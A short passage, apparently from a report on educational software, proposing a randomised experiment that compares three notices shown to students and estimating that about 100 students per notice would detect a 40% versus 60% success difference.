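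A provider could settle much of this with a small experiment, showing each student one of the three notices at random and counting how many find a correct explanation within ten minutes. If 40% succeed after one notice and 60% after another, about 100 students per notice would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each student should see the notice at least four times, on different questions, because in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues the benefit of a stated reason had mostly disappeared by then.
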